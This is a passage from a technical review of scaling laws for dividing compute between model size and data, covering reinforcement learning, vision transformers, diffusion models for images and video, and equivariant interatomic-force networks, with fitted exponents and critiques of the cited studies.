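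The measured constants vary so much that the best balance between σ and network size differs from task to task. According to the fits, when σ doubles, the network should be only 15% larger for a robot learning to crawl, but about six times larger for one learning to stand. Fu and colleagues ran the crawling task at least 50 times for each combination of σ and network size, and the best combination at a given budget still did not follow a predictable trend. The data and compute needed were much more predictable, because many combinations performed almost equally well.

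They then compared ways of using extra compute, measuring how many new steps each needed to reach the same score:

| Use of the extra compute | Average data needed | Median data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network and higher σ, as the law prescribes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, with one batch size throughout | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Larger network only | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Higher σ only | 1.26 | 1.18 |

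From this they recommend enlarging the network and raising σ mildly. The advantage over enlarging the network alone is small, and their law for the number of steps is off by about 10% on the combinations used to fit it and 18% on combinations beyond those.

They also leave batch size out of their measure of compute, on the grounds that a graphics processor handles a batch in parallel and takes little more time over a larger one. That suits a laboratory whose main constraint is time. But a batch twice as large takes twice as many FLOPs, and large networks are the ones that benefit from large batches. The recommendation would therefore favour large networks less if the budget were measured in FLOPs, as it is for language models.

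Kim and colleagues went much further in the same direction with FlashSAC, a value-based method for robots. They ran 1,024 simulations at once and made only 2 updates for every 1,024 new steps. Their networks had 2.5 million parameters, while comparable methods use 0.2 to 0.5 million. Each batch held 2,048 steps, so each new step was used in training about four times on average. With σ at 1 and batches of 512, it would be used about 512 times.

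On more than 60 tasks, FlashSAC outperformed both PPO, a standard method that discards old steps, and strong value-based methods, with the largest gains on the most complex robots. It also cut the training time for a walking humanoid from hours to minutes. FlashSAC keeps a large critic stable in several ways, such as limiting the size of its weights and gradients, so its success can't be credited to the split alone. The results still show that heavy replay is unnecessary when a simulator can supply steps quickly.

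### When a long horizon stops progress

In the digit task, a long horizon only adds noise, which averages out with more data. A long horizon is a worse problem for a critic that learns from its own estimates. The critic's target for each step includes its estimate for the next step, which it learned from its estimate for the step after that, and so on to the end of the task. Any systematic error in these estimates accumulates from step to step, and more data does not remove it.

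In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in simulated robots that learned entirely from recordings. They trained four standard methods, three of them value-based, on four long tasks with up to a billion recorded steps, about 1,000 times the usual amount. Every method failed completely on the hardest task, which involved moving eight cubes. Enlarging the networks up to 35-fold, to 591 million parameters, improved results on some tasks, but not enough to master them.

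To isolate the cause, they built a task like a combination lock. The agent moves along a row of up to 4,096 positions, and at each one, choosing the wrong one of two actions sends it back to the start. They compared an algorithm that uses one reward before relying on its own estimate with one that uses 64. Both have to learn the same correct answers, but the second passes its estimates along the chain 64 times less often. The one-step version's performance fell faster as the lock grew longer.

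Shortening the horizon in similar ways also made the robot methods scale much better with data, even with networks of the original size. Park and colleagues did not fit an allocation law, so their results give no exponent. But the results limit where we can apply Hilton and colleagues' claim that horizon changes only the coefficient, which was derived for a different kind of algorithm on a task with independent steps. Where errors accumulate, performance can level off far below the maximum, and then no split of the budget between model size and data will reach the target.

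### When a smaller network overtakes a larger one

All the allocation laws above imply that the best network never shrinks as the budget grows. In Craftax, the dungeon game, Zheng and colleagues found an exception between about $3 \times 10^{13}$ and $10^{15}$ FLOPs. The larger of two networks performed better at $10^{14}$ FLOPs, the smaller at $3 \times 10^{14}$, and the larger again at $10^{15}$.

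Their explanation is that the agent can leave the first level without fighting. On most levels, it must defeat at least eight enemies to unlock the way down, but on the first level the door to the dungeon is always open. Fighting there still brings rewards. Stone surrounds the door, which makes it harder to reach than an enemy is to defeat, so the agent learns to fight first. Later it learns to enter the dungeon, which is more rewarding, and stops fighting.

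An agent would need a larger network to hold a growing set of skills. Here the agent drops one skill as it gains another, so its network can reuse the same capacity. A smaller network then has the advantage because it gets more steps of experience for the same compute.

The agents' skills during training fit this account. Up to $10^{14}$ FLOPs, networks of both sizes rarely entered the dungeon and improved mainly by fighting better. At $3 \times 10^{14}$ they had learned to enter it and were avoiding battles. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless call the explanation a conjecture. The change of skill and the reversal happened together, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. A direct test would lock the first door as well, so that the agent could not give up fighting, and check whether the reversal disappeared.

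They link the reversal to an effect that Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) described in *Ray Interference*, which occurs in agents that control their own future data. Once such an agent is good at one thing, it mostly generates data about that thing and learns little about the rest. It then goes through a series of plateaus, learning one skill at a time even when learning several together would be faster.

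The exponent of 0.43 for Craftax describes budgets above the reversal, because Zheng and colleagues measured the best network sizes only from $10^{15}$ FLOPs upwards. They also left the $10^{14}$ budget out when they fitted their laws for batch size and learning rate. A laboratory that ran its small trials only at $10^{14}$ and $3 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs would have concluded that networks should shrink as budgets grow.

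Zheng and colleagues expect that an algorithm other than A2C might scale differently. A value-based agent would still have its early battles in the replay buffer after finding the dungeon, so it might keep both skills and need the larger network throughout.

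## Images and video: what counts as model size

In the formulas for language models, model size is the number of parameters. A language model uses each parameter about once per token, so the parameter count also determines the compute per token. Two image models with the same number of parameters, however, can differ several-fold in FLOPs per image, depending on how finely each one divides the image. A study of images or video therefore has to define size as either the parameter count or the compute per example.

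### From pixels to tokens

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. An input matrix turns the 768 numbers in each patch (256 pixels with three colour values each) into a vector whose length is the network's width. The transformer then works as it does on text.

Halving the side of the patch to 8 pixels gives 28 × 28 = 784 tokens. The network applies the same matrices to every token, so it needs almost no extra parameters, but it has to do far more work. For a network with 12 layers, a width of 768 and a feed-forward size of 3,072, the counts are:

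| | 16-pixel patches | 8-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per image | 196 | 784 |
| Parameters in the 12 layers | 84.9 million | 84.9 million |
| Parameters for patches and positions | 0.74 million | 0.75 million |
| Forward FLOPs in the matrices | 33.3 billion | 133.2 billion |
| Forward FLOPs in attention | 1.4 billion | 22.7 billion |
| Total FLOPs per forward pass | 34.7 billion | 155.8 billion |

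Quadrupling the number of tokens raises the compute per image 4.5-fold. The rise is more than fourfold because attention compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows 16-fold.

Doubling the resolution to 448 pixels while keeping 16-pixel patches has the same effect. *Getting ViT in Shape* (Alabdulmohsin, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for a vision transformer with 428 million parameters. One forward pass takes 221 billion FLOPs on a 224-pixel image, 672 billion at 384 pixels and 1,374 billion at 518 pixels. Accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, rises from 88.9% to 90.0% and then 90.3%. The parameter count is the same in all three cases, so it cannot explain the gain.

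In the allocation formula, the number of tokens per image affects k, the FLOPs per parameter per example. If D counts images, halving the patch side raises k and makes the best model at a given budget smaller. If D counts tokens, k stays near 6, but each token covers a quarter of the area and the model probably learns less from it, which changes the constant B. The allocation exponent is the same either way as long as the patch size and resolution stay fixed, but it would differ for a laboratory that raised the resolution as its budget grew.

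### The first measurements

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, extended the 2020 language analysis to images and video. Their transformers generated pictures one token at a time, as a language model generates text. Each pixel took three tokens, so an 8 × 8 picture took 192 tokens and a 32 × 32 picture took 3,072.

The allocation exponent was 0.64 for 8 × 8 images, 0.75 for 16 × 16 and 0.65 for 32 × 32. It was 0.71 for video, which a separate network first compressed into 256 tokens per frame. Henighan and colleagues concluded that the exponent is about 0.7 for every kind of data they tried, and that training data should therefore grow only as about $N^{0.4}$.

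The agreement with the 0.73 for text is weaker evidence of a universal law than it first seemed, because the text figure came from similar methods and fell to about one half when later researchers counted parameters fully and tuned each model. Hilton and colleagues quote the 0.65 for 32 × 32 images next to their own game results and describe it as less carefully measured than the Chinchilla exponent. The exponent also rose and then fell as resolution increased, which suggests that this method has an error of around 0.1.

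*Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) varied both network size and the amount of data for image classification. Its largest network, with two billion parameters, reached a then-record 90.45% on ImageNet. According to *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025), Zhai and colleagues found a power law that levels off at both ends. Small networks soon stopped gaining from more images, while large ones kept improving even on datasets of billions of images. The two-term loss formula describes the same pattern.

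### Finding the best shape as well as the best size

Two transformers with the same parameter count can differ in shape, that is, in width, depth and feed-forward size. Width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, and depth is the number of layers. Each layer has a feed-forward part that expands each token's list and then shrinks it again, and the feed-forward size is the length of the expanded list.

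Shape seemed to matter little for the loss of language models, but earlier work on image networks had found that it mattered a good deal. Henighan and colleagues had already found that image models do best when they are much deeper for their width than language models. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore fitted a separate law to each dimension. If x is the width, depth or feed-forward size, and C the compute, they assume that the error is

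$$f(x,C) = \varepsilon + P x^{-u} + \left(Q x^{v} + R\right) C^{-z}$$

where ε is the irreducible error and the other letters are fitted constants. The term $P x^{-u}$ is the error of a network that is too small in that dimension, like $A/N^\alpha$ in the language formula. The last term is the error from too little training. It falls as compute grows, and it is larger for larger networks because they get through fewer images on the same budget. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives the best value of x:

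$$x^* = \left(\frac{uP}{vQ}\right)^{\frac{1}{u+v}} C^{s}, \qquad s = \frac{z}{u+v}$$

The language formula is the special case in which x is the number of parameters, $u = \alpha$, and $v = z = \beta$. The exponent s is then $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, as before.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measured the constants in two stages. They began with a large network (width 1,968, 40 layers, feed-forward size 6,144) and shrank one dimension at a time through six values, keeping the other two large so that they would not limit performance. These runs gave the exponents, which determine how fast each dimension should grow. To find a starting size for this growth, they trained many small networks on 600 million images each and picked one that performed best for its compute, with a width of 608, 10 layers and a feed-forward size of 928. The two stages took 115 training runs in total, while Hoffmann and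 colleagues used over 400 to optimise the parameter count alone.

They judged each network by freezing it after training and fitting a simple classifier to its outputs, using ten labelled photographs per ImageNet category. The exponents were 0.22 for width, 0.45 for depth and 0.60 for feed-forward size. Using 5 or 25 photographs per category instead barely changed the exponents.

The three laws can't all apply in full at once. The number of feed-forward parameters scales with depth times width times feed-forward size, so it would grow as $C^{1.27}$, faster than the budget. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues instead gave each dimension an equal share of the increase, which divides each exponent by three. With ten times the compute, the best network is then about 18% wider and 41% deeper, and its feed-forward size is 58% larger. Its parameter count rises about 2.5-fold, so the allocation exponent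 is about 0.40, and the number of images rises fourfold. They chose equal shares for simplicity and acknowledge that another split might work better, so 0.40 is less firmly established than the three exponents it is derived from.

"Getting ViT in Shape" tested the recipe by training a network of the recommended shape with the same compute as an existing network, ViT-g/14. The result, SoViT-400m/14, has a width of 1,152, 27 layers and a feed-forward size of 4,304. Both networks used about $9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, counting forward passes only. The "/14" in their names is the patch size in pixels.

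| | SoViT-400m/14 | ViT-g/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 428 million | 1,011 million |
| Images seen in training | 40 billion | 16 billion |
| FLOPs per 518-pixel image | 1,374 billion | 3,208 billion |
| ImageNet accuracy after further training on ImageNet | 90.3% | 90.2% |
| ImageNet accuracy from ten labelled photographs per category | 84.1% | 84.0% |
| Score for labelling every pixel of a scene | 43.7 | 44.8 |

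The smaller network matches the larger one on classification and takes less than half the compute to run. It does worse at labelling every pixel. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues report this as a limitation, since a different shape might suit that task.

This comparison changes size and shape together, so it cannot separate their effects, but a smaller experiment does. ViT-B/14 reached 76.6% accuracy with ten labelled photographs per category, and SoViT-150m/14, a network with the recommended shape and size, reached 78.5% on the same budget. A third network with ViT-B's proportions and SoViT-150m's parameter count fell in between, so both size and shape helped. Changing one dimension of the recommended network at a time, with total compute fixed, lowered the accuracy, and changing the width lowered it most.

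The recipe also worked for image captioning and visual question answering, where the exponents were 0.25, 0.49 and 0.62. However, the best small network for those tasks had a different shape from the best small classifier, so a new task would require repeating the second stage, which takes little compute. The formula also assumes unlimited data, but the training set held about three billion images. SoViT-400m/14 was therefore trained on each image about 13 times, and ViT-g/14 about five times.

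### Measuring size in FLOPs

The number of FLOPs per parameter varies widely among image networks, so several researchers measure size by the FLOPs in one forward pass. Hilton and colleagues chose this measure based on their experiments on the Procgen games, where they made one family of networks wider and another deeper. At the same budget, the best network in the deeper family seemed to have far fewer parameters than the best in the wider family.

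Most of that gap came from how parameters were counted. These networks consist mostly of convolutional layers, which reuse their parameters across the image, but end with a dense layer, which uses each parameter once per image. For the deeper family, Hilton and colleagues counted only the part of the network they were enlarging, which left out the dense layer. That layer would have added 16% to 90% of the parameters but at most 2% of the FLOPs. When they plotted the best size in FLOPs per forward pass, the laws for the two families became much more similar.

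Counting FLOPs makes the result less sensitive to such choices, which matters because the embedding table shifted the exponent for text considerably. Hilton and colleagues suggest FLOPs as the better measure when networks differ greatly in FLOPs per parameter, but leave open whether FLOPs per parameter should be a separate variable in the scaling law.

Model size is also ambiguous for sparse networks. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer holds many small feed-forward networks but sends each token through only a few of them, so most of the parameters are idle for any one token. *Chimera* (Ge, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an image and video model from Adobe with 56 such networks per layer, of which each token uses eight. The model has 11 billion parameters but activates only 2 billion per token, and the paper's scaling laws use the activated number. *How Far Are We from Removing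 the Visual Encoder?* (2026), a study of models that learn from images and text without a separate image network, instead defines size as the FLOPs per token, M, so the budget is $C = MD$.

FLOPs have drawbacks too. Some software counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the total. FLOPs also predict training time well only across similar networks, such as the vision transformers in the shape study, where the correlation was about 0.99. More importantly, FLOPs per image depend on patch size as well as network size. Smaller patches raise the FLOPs without adding parameters, and there is no reason to expect the loss to respond in the same way to smaller patches as to a larger network. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used 14-pixel patches throughout their search. They checked afterwards that their network still did well with other patch sizes, but they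 note that this does not rule out a better network.

### Models that generate pictures and video

Most recent work on how to divide compute between model size and training time for visual models concerns diffusion models. Training mixes each picture with random noise in a random proportion, and the network predicts the difference between the noise and the picture. To generate a picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. The average squared error of its predictions is a smooth loss, which researchers can use as they use test loss for language models.

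*Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles, 2023) replaced the convolutional networks then common in diffusion models with transformers. Image quality was closely correlated with the FLOPs per forward pass. Quality was measured by FID, the distance between the statistics of generated images and those of real ones, so lower is better.

*Scaling Laws for Diffusion Transformers* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2024) applied the isoFLOP method to diffusion transformers at budgets from $10^{17}$ to $6 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs. The loss followed a power law in compute, and its trend matched the trend in FID. As the budget increased, the best model size grew faster than the best amount of data.

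Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026), in the Luma AI study *Abra*, think this rule would leave large models undertrained. The earlier fits stopped below $10^{19}$ FLOPs, and the study extrapolated them to $10^{21}$. Chickering and colleagues trained six networks of 60 million to 2 billion parameters at budgets from $10^{19}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOPs, using 512-pixel pictures that a fixed network had compressed into 1,024 tokens each.

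The loss in diffusion training is very noisy. Over 10,000 steps, the difference from one batch to the next was four to seven times larger than the improvement in reducible loss. Chickering and colleagues therefore evaluated a running average of each network's parameters on a separate set of images, which gave much smoother loss curves. They also scaled the learning rate with network size so that a value tuned on small networks would also work on large ones.

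The allocation exponent was 0.47, close to an even split. The best ratio was about 200 image tokens per parameter, ten times the figure for language. Nearly every way of fitting the curves gave a ratio between 183 and 202, but evaluation noise alone could put it anywhere between 180 and 270. A fit of the whole loss surface failed to determine the constants. The larger networks also trained on the same 100 million images more than once, which departs from the assumption that every step uses new data. The largest had gone through the set almost four times when it reached the best ratio.

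Ge and colleagues trained networks of 29 sizes, from 55 million to 4 billion activated parameters, and none completed an epoch. All three of the Chinchilla study's methods gave exponents between 0.48 and 0.52 for images. The fitted constants imply roughly 80 tokens per activated parameter for a network with a billion activated parameters, trained on 256-pixel images. Chickering and colleagues found 165 at the same resolution. Both are well above the 20 for language, but one is about twice the other. The two groups used different architectures, data and image compression methods, any of which could affect the coefficient.

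Resolution affects it too. Chickering and colleagues trained their middle-sized networks at four resolutions and found that the best number of tokens per parameter rose, although each picture also contained more tokens:

| Picture size | Tokens per picture | Best tokens per parameter | Pictures for a billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 pixels | 256 | 165 | 640 million |
| 384 pixels | 576 | 202 | 350 million |
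| 512 pixels | 1,024 | 235 | 230 million |
| 768 pixels | 2,304 | 247 | 110 million |

A model of high-resolution images therefore needs more tokens but fewer images. The differences between neighbouring rows are smaller than the measurement noise, and the fits assume an exponent of exactly 0.5 because the largest network had only 500 million parameters, so the overall rise is more reliable than any single value.

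The evidence for video is less conclusive. *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (2024) argues that developers need to determine the best model size and hyperparameters before a large run, because video models are so expensive to train. According to Chickering and colleagues, however, its laws are based on networks of at most 250 million parameters. Ge and colleagues found exponents of 0.54 to 0.56 for short, low-resolution clips, and suggest that a video model needs more capacity because it has to learn motion as well as appearance. But their amounts of data varied only about fivefold, so an 80% interval for their surface fit runs from 0.47 to 0.80, which is too wide to show that video needs a different exponent from images.

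Together with the older studies, the exponents for model size are:

| Study | Task | Allocation exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Henighan and colleagues | Generating images token by token | 0.64 to 0.75 |
| Henighan and colleagues | Generating video token by token | 0.71 |
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | Classifying images | About 0.40 |
| Liang and colleagues | Image diffusion | Above 0.5 |
| Chickering and colleagues | Image diffusion | 0.47 |
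| Ge and colleagues | Image diffusion | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| Ge and colleagues | Video diffusion | 0.54 to 0.56 |

The newer studies did not reproduce the exponent of 0.7 reported in 2020. The comparison is inexact because they used diffusion or classification rather than predicting one token at a time, but tuning probably explains much of the change, as it did for text. Ge and colleagues tested this directly and found that with their rescaling rules, the best base learning rate stayed near $10^{-3}$ as the network grew 56-fold, whereas with standard settings it drifted and some runs became unstable. The remaining spread in exponents still matters over long extrapolations, since 0.40 and 0.56 give model sizes that differ threefold after a thousandfold increase in compute.

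### What a wrong split costs, and by which measure

Chickering and colleagues also argue that overtraining, which means training a smaller-than-optimal network on more data, does little harm to diffusion models. At a fixed budget, using twice the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters raised the loss by less than 0.5%. In one collection of language-model runs, the same error raised the largest model's loss by about 4%. They found undertraining far more harmful, and advise choosing the smaller network when in doubt.

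The advice is reasonable, but the contrast with language is doubtful. The refitted Chinchilla constants imply that doubling the ratio at a fixed budget raises a language model's loss by only 0.1% to 0.2%, so language models tolerate the change as well as diffusion models do. The 4% may therefore reflect how those language runs were set up. Under the same formula, small errors in either direction raise the loss by about the same amount. If undertraining is much worse than overtraining for diffusion models, their early training probably falls outside the range where the formula holds.

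The best split also depends on the measure of quality. By FID, data should grow much faster than model size, but by CLIPScore, which rates how well a picture matches its caption, model size should grow faster than data. Chickering and colleagues tuned how strongly the caption steers the picture separately for each network and measure, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the disagreement. Liang and colleagues found that loss and FID improve together, which is consistent with this disagreement because two measures can both improve with compute and still favour different networks at a given budget.

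The mix of training data has a similar effect. Ge and colleagues varied the ratio of pictures to video clips and measured image and video loss separately. Image loss was lowest with about four pictures per clip at $10^{18}$ FLOPs and three per clip at $10^{19}$. Video loss was always lowest with equal numbers of pictures and clips. That was the most video-heavy mix they tried, so the true optimum may contain more video. An error in the mix raised the loss much less than an error in model size.

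Diffusion networks also learn features that are useful for recognising objects. Chickering and colleagues tested this by fitting a simple ImageNet classifier to the features inside each network. At a given compute budget, the best networks for recognition were larger and had trained on far fewer tokens per parameter than the best generators, but the gap narrowed as compute grew. The researchers estimate that one network would be best for both at about $5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs and 6 billion parameters, which is five times their largest budget and three times their largest network.

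## Interatomic forces: whether architecture changes the law

Most of the studies so far fitted only one family of networks each, so they could not show whether a different design would make loss fall faster as the budget grows. Chemists and materials scientists can test this more directly because they train networks of very different designs to predict the forces between atoms.

### Energies, forces and rotations

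The input is a list of atoms, each with its chemical element and its position in space. The network predicts the energy E of the whole group and the force on each atom, which has a direction as well as a strength. The force on atom i is

$$f_i = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_i}$$

where $x_i$ is its position, so the force pushes the atom towards lower energy. A simulation moves every atom a tiny step along its force, computes the new forces, and repeats this millions of times to show how a molecule folds or a crystal melts.

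The training examples come from density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method whose compute grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons. A trained network gives nearly the same results with far less compute. Its loss is the average error in energy and force, which is smooth enough to fit scaling laws to. Each atom counts as a token.

If someone turns a water molecule by 90 degrees, its energy stays the same and the force on each atom turns by 90 degrees too. A network is equivariant if its outputs always follow its inputs in this way:

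$$f(g\cdot x) = g\cdot f(x)$$

for every rotation g. Some designs guarantee this for any setting of their parameters. To a network without that guarantee, a turned molecule is a new input, and it has to learn from examples that the forces turn as well. The usual method is data augmentation, which adds randomly rotated copies of the training structures with their forces rotated to match.

Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, estimate how many copies each symmetry would take. They assume that the energy changes noticeably over about 0.1 Å (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre) and that the relevant neighbours lie within 4 Å. Covering a sphere of that radius takes $4\pi(4)^2/(0.1)^2$, or about 20,000 rotations. That is feasible, especially since a large dataset already contains similar groups of atoms at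 many angles. Covering every ordering of 30 identical neighbours would take 30! copies, which is impossible. Nearly all designs therefore build in symmetry under reordering, but developers can choose to leave out rotational symmetry.

The common assumption is that choosing an equivariant network over a plain one changes only the coefficient of a scaling law. If the plain network needs m times as many examples to reach the same loss, its data term is $B(m/D)^\beta$, which has a larger constant but the same exponent. The two loss curves are then parallel lines on logarithmic axes. Under this assumption, a plain design that runs faster on ordinary hardware could make up the difference, and building in symmetry would matter less as budgets grow.

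### Four designs on 34 million molecules

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, tested the assumption on 34 million electrically neutral molecules from the Open Molecules dataset, which contain about 920 million atoms. In their main experiments, every run made a single pass through the data. All four of their designs use message passing, in which each atom repeatedly collects information from the atoms near it. They differ in the geometric information that the messages carry:

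- The plain network receives the relative positions of neighbouring atoms as raw numbers and has no built-in rotational symmetry.
- EGNN passes ordinary vectors, which turn with the molecule.
- GemNet-OC uses distances and angles among up to four atoms at once. These do not change when the molecule turns.
- eSEN passes higher-order tensors, which describe more detailed directional patterns than a vector can and also turn with the molecule.

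To compare budgets, the researchers wrote the training compute as

$$C = 3\kappa ND$$

where κ is the number of FLOPs per parameter per atom in a forward pass, and the 3 covers the forward and backward passes. They recorded the FLOPs for many combinations of N and D and fitted a straight line for each design. For the plain network κ was about 2, which gives the familiar 6ND. The equivariant designs had larger values because they apply each parameter to several components of a vector or tensor.

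They fitted the loss with both the envelope method and the Chinchilla formula for the whole loss surface. The table gives the size exponent α, the data exponent β and the exponent of loss along the compute-optimal frontier. The last two columns are calculated from these exponents.

| Design | α | β | Frontier exponent | Allocation exponent | Compute needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
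| Plain | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.142 | 0.53 | 130 times |
| EGNN | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 | 0.50 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.255 | 0.49 | 15 times |
| eSEN | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.403 | 0.48 | 5.6 times |

The lines are far from parallel. On the fitted frontiers, the plain network's loss is about 4.4 times eSEN's at $10^{17}$ FLOPs, and this ratio grows by a factor of 1.8 with every tenfold increase in compute. The frontier exponents agree fairly well with $\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ from the surface fit. The largest disagreement is for EGNN, at 0.173 against 0.195.

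The allocation exponent stays near one half in all four designs, so model size and data should still grow together. The exponent depends only on the ratio of α to β, and both rise by similar factors from one design to the next, so a design can have a much steeper law without changing how to divide the budget. The even split is less certain for larger eSEN models. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh note that the developers of UMA, a family of models with the same basic design as eSEN, found that model size should grow faster than data when they trained on molecules and materials together.

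Ngo and Ravanbakhsh read the result as evidence for building in more symmetry. But symmetry alone cannot explain why frontier exponents range from 0.17 to 0.40 across EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN, since all three respect rotations exactly. The designs also differ in depth, in how far each atom's neighbourhood reaches, and in how much geometric detail a message holds. A cleaner comparison within eSEN found that raising the maximum order of its tensors from 2 to 4 made the frontier steeper, which supports the narrower claim that richer geometric information steepens the law.

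The size of the effect is also hard to explain in theory. One theory ties the exponents to the number of dimensions in the data. These molecules have 27 atoms on average, so their positions have 81 dimensions, and rotation accounts for only three of them. Removing those three should barely change an exponent, yet β more than doubled.

The limited range of model sizes is a weakness. The researchers enlarged each design until it filled the memory of one graphics processor (GPU), which took 79 million parameters for the plain network but 3.7 million for eSEN. The eSEN sizes span a factor of only about eight, so its α of 0.82 was fitted over a narrow range. The researchers also took eSEN's settings from earlier papers, while they tuned the other three designs themselves.

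### Counting GPU-hours as well as FLOPs

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, found that networks with the same nominal FLOPs could differ tenfold in training time. Equivariant designs often do many small operations that leave much of a GPU idle. A laboratory that rents GPUs pays for the time, so a law fitted only to FLOPs could understate what equivariant designs cost to train.

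Ngo and Ravanbakhsh therefore trained every model on the same type of GPU and fitted the loss again against GPU-hours, including time spent loading data and running validation. The slopes were in the same order as for FLOPs, so the gap in loss also widened with training time.

Low GPU utilisation shifts the equivariant designs' scaling lines sideways. If eSEN took ten times as long per FLOP as the plain network at every size, its loss for a given number of hours would be $10^{0.403}$, or 2.5, times higher than the FLOP law suggests. Because eSEN's advantage grows by a factor of 1.8 with every tenfold increase in compute, it would make up the difference after about one and a half more orders of magnitude. Its exponent would change only if GPU utilisation varied with model size, as it does for small models in Brehmer and colleagues' experiments.

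Scaling laws measured in GPU-hours also go out of date faster than those measured in FLOPs. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) reports that new software libraries have sped up equivariant operations without changing what the networks compute. A law fitted in GPU-hours before such a change would understate how well equivariant designs now perform per GPU-hour.

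### The case for plain networks

An earlier result from Brehmer and colleagues fits the common assumption better. They compared a standard transformer with an equivariant one at budgets from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOPs. The models predicted how three to ten solid objects move when they fall and collide, given the objects' positions at two moments.

Brehmer and colleagues found that the equivariant transformer had about half the loss of the plain network at every budget, but its advantage did not grow with budget. The loss exponents were 0.268 for the plain network and 0.236 for the equivariant one, with overlapping error ranges. The allocation exponents were 0.29 and 0.68, and their error ranges were far apart. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh instead found different loss exponents and similar allocation exponents.

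Architecture can change either the frontier exponent or the allocation exponent while leaving the other about the same, depending on how it shifts α and β. The plain transformer had α = 0.91 and β = 0.38, and the equivariant one had α = 0.35 and β = 0.73, so the two exponents roughly swapped. Swapping α and β leaves the frontier exponent, $\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, unchanged but turns an allocation exponent of a into 1 − a. In the molecular study α and β rose together, which raises the frontier exponent but leaves the allocation exponent about the same.

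Brehmer and colleagues suggest that their equivariant network can represent free fall with very few parameters and needs many more only to predict collisions precisely. Its best size would then start small and grow quickly as compute increases. They also tuned hyperparameters by hand and used one batch size for every run. Their exponents may partly reflect these settings, since tuning moved the allocation exponent for text by 0.1 or more.

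They also tested whether augmentation can replace built-in symmetry. With the budget fixed at $10^{18}$ FLOPs, they shrank the dataset until the networks trained on each example thousands of times. The plain transformer did much worse than the equivariant one, but matched it when trained with random rotations and reflections in every epoch. When each example appeared only once, augmentation made no difference.

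The molecular results are consistent with this last finding but also show its limit. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained the plain network on 1% of their molecules for 100 epochs. Without augmentation, it eventually overfitted and stopped following the power law. With random rotations, it returned to a frontier exponent of 0.14, the same as for fresh data. Augmentation can therefore make old molecules as useful as new ones, but the plain network's exponent was small even with new molecules. eSEN, trained on the same 1%, continued to widen its lead.

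Two other substitutes did no better. Adding a penalty for wrong answers on five rotated copies of each molecule raised β slightly, lowered α, and left the frontier exponent unchanged. It also multiplied training compute by six. Averaging a trained network's predictions over many rotations lowered the loss slightly, but adding more rotations soon stopped helping.

The symmetry argument is harder to reconcile with large models that perform well without built-in symmetry. Bigi and colleagues adapted PET, an existing design that applies a transformer to each atom's neighbourhood and has no built-in rotational symmetry, to large datasets. On a set of drug-like molecules, a PET model with 190 million parameters had lower energy errors than eSEN in all seven test groups, and lower force errors in five. PET trained for three times as many epochs, but judging by how fast the two models run, they used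 about the same compute.

Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, also removed the neighbour lists. Their transformer receives only elements, coordinates, and the molecule's charge and spin. At a billion parameters, it had energy and force errors competitive with those of an equivariant network trained with the same compute. Their isoFLOP profiles had a clear best model size at each compute budget.

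These results conflict with a simple extrapolation of the exponents in the table, which would put plain networks far behind at this scale. The most likely reason is that the exponent of 0.142 describes one plain design and does not extend to every network without built-in symmetry. The training method matters too. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained an ordinary transformer, and its loss stopped improving almost at once, whereas Kreiman and colleagues first trained theirs to sort energies and forces into ranges, and then to predict exact values. Creed and colleagues describe the choice between built-in and learned symmetry as an open debate, and report that equivariance often loses its efficiency advantage when researchers account for the extra parameters it adds.

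A model can also have low error without being exactly symmetric. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) used a strict test to score trained models on how well they preserve rotational symmetry. Models with built-in symmetry scored above 0.98, while PET and similar models scored near zero. Bigi and colleagues show that simple corrections, such as rotating the whole system to a random angle at each simulation step, limit the practical damage.

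### Materials, and laws that bend

Crystals and metals offer another test, though at a smaller scale. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models*, Trikha, Chu and colleagues (2025) trained a plain transformer and EquiformerV2, an equivariant network, on samples from a set of 118 million inorganic structures. The equivariant network's loss scaled as the amount of data to the power −0.242 and as model size to the power −0.383. For the plain transformer, the exponents were −0.052 and −0.120.

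The contrast has the same direction as in the molecular study, but the plain transformer's exponents mean little. Most of those models settled at a loss of 40, the loss from predicting zero force on every atom. Some learned something, but only above about $10^{15}$ FLOPs, and the best reached a loss of about 25, against 3 for EquiformerV2. This resembles the early stage in the jet study, where the loss did not yet follow a power law.

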